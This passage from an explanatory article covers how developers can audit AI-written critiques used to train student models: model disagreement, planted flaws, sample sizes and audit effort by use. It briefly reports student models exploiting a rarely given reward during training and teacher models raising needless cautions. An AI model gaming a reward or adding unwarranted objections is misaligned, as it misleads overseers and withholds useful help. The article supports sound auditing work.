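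The effect of such an error depends on how the developer uses the critiques. If the critiques were right and the scores wrong, a student model trained only to write the critiques would have been unaffected, but one trained on the scores would have learned to prefer answers that GPT-4 had judged to be bad. A simple check could have caught the mismatch before release. A model would predict each score from the critique alone, and a person would review the cases where the predicted and recorded scores differed most.

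### Where models disagree

Disagreement between models can also show people where to look. Berlin and Swanda had models from different companies apply the same written definition. When the models disagreed about a conversation, another step traced the disagreement to a section of the definition and drafted a change for a person to accept, edit or reject. They didn't settle cases by majority vote, because a disagreement often meant the rule was unclear.

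This approach is easy to apply to critiques. If one model accepts the objection that an answer should have recommended a doctor and another rejects it, a person reviewing the disagreement may find no rule for when medical advice needs a referral. Adding one would resolve many similar cases at once, instead of correcting a single critique.

Disagreement between people and models can also expose human mistakes. Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most of the human annotators disagreed with most of the models. They found that annotators regularly assigned a conversation to only one category when it belonged to several, and that they regularly reacted to alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the written rules.

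Agreement between models is much less informative than disagreement, because even models from different companies share many errors. People should therefore read some of the critiques that the models agree on. Suppose two models assess 1,000 critiques and disagree on 80. A person could read those 80 and a random 60 of the other 920. Even if all 60 were sound, about 45 of the 920 (almost 5%) could still be faulty.

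### What an audit should measure

A useful audit measures several things separately, because a teacher can do well on one and badly on another. The last column of the table distinguishes experimental evidence, mostly from other subjects, from reasoning about critiques of values.

| Measure | Method | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | Two readers mark each objection true, false or disputed. | Experiment: less precise critiques of video captions made trained models worse. Extending this to values is reasoning. |
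| Misses | Plant known flaws in good answers and count how many the teacher reports. | Experiment: planted bugs revealed misses in code reviews. Using planted flaws for conduct is reasoning. |
| Unfounded critiques | Check the reasons separately from the verdict. | Experiment: correct verdicts often came with bad reasons, and rewarding both improved judges. |
| Patterns by topic and source | Read a fixed number from each group and count verdicts and common phrases. | Experiment: small models learned consistent errors more readily than random ones. The sample sizes come from calculation. |
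| Needless caution | Give the teacher harmless answers that look alarming and count its objections. | Reasoning, supported by experiments on refusals. |
| Effects on the student | Sample several outputs per question, including questions unlike the corpus. | Experiment: a planted error appeared in sampled outputs but almost never in greedy ones. |

A tester could plant a flaw in the ibuprofen answer by deleting the warning about ulcers or inserting a false claim that the combination is safe for everyone. To check for fairness, the tester could change only the nationality of the person in a question and see whether the teacher's criticism changes. The tester should mix the altered answers with untouched ones, so that a teacher can't do well by objecting to everything.

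Sixty planted flaws give only a rough estimate of a teacher's recall. If the teacher reports 45 of them, its recall for flaws of this kind is probably between 63% and 84%. This is enough to distinguish a teacher that finds most such flaws from one that misses most, but not to compare two good teachers. It is also weak evidence about recall for subtle flaws that the testers did not think to plant.

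A tester needs to compare the student with the same model before training. If training has introduced an unwanted habit that appears in 2% of outputs, the tester needs about 149 independent outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester should also compare the student with one trained on the same questions and answers without the critiques, because the answers alone could have changed the student's behavior.

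### Matching the effort to the use

When the critique is the training target, the model trains on every sentence in it, so readers should check the reasons as well as the verdicts. They should delete or rewrite false objections, not just correct the final score. Experiments on judges trained with GPT-4's critiques suggest that a judge can pick up a preference from the wording even when the verdicts are the same. For a corpus of 50,000 critiques on 20 topics, the sample of 580 would take one reader roughly 48 to 145 hours, or twice that in total if two readers each check the whole sample. The experiments don't provide a safe error rate for critiques of conduct, so whether this much checking is enough for a particular use is a matter of judgment.

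When the critique is used only as context for the revision, reviewers should focus on the revised answer. They can compare the answers before and after revision without first reading the critique, and note whether the revision removed useful information or added needless warnings. If the revision is good, a false critique may do no harm, as Constitutional AI's often inaccurate critiques suggest. Reviewers should still read the critiques behind bad revisions, because a false objection that recurs there will probably spoil other revisions on the same topic. If the critique is included in the student's training data, reviewers should check it as they would a training target.

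When the critique is used as a reward, the developer should concentrate on checking verdicts and misses. Experiments with planted triggers showed that a student can learn to exploit an approval that was rare before training, so auditing only at the start isn't enough. A developer with time to read 560 critiques could read 14 per topic before training and another 14 per topic partway through, drawing the second set from critiques of the student's latest answers. This even split is based on reasoning, and no experiment has tested it. If the student's reward rises while people see no improvement in its answers, the developer should stop training and read the highest-scoring answers.

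In all three uses, the kind of error matters more than whether the whole corpus meets a single accuracy threshold. Scattered errors in 5% of critiques may be tolerable, especially if the student model learns only from good revisions. But a false objection repeated throughout a topic is a reason to rewrite or remove that topic's critiques, even if they make up less than 1% of the corpus.
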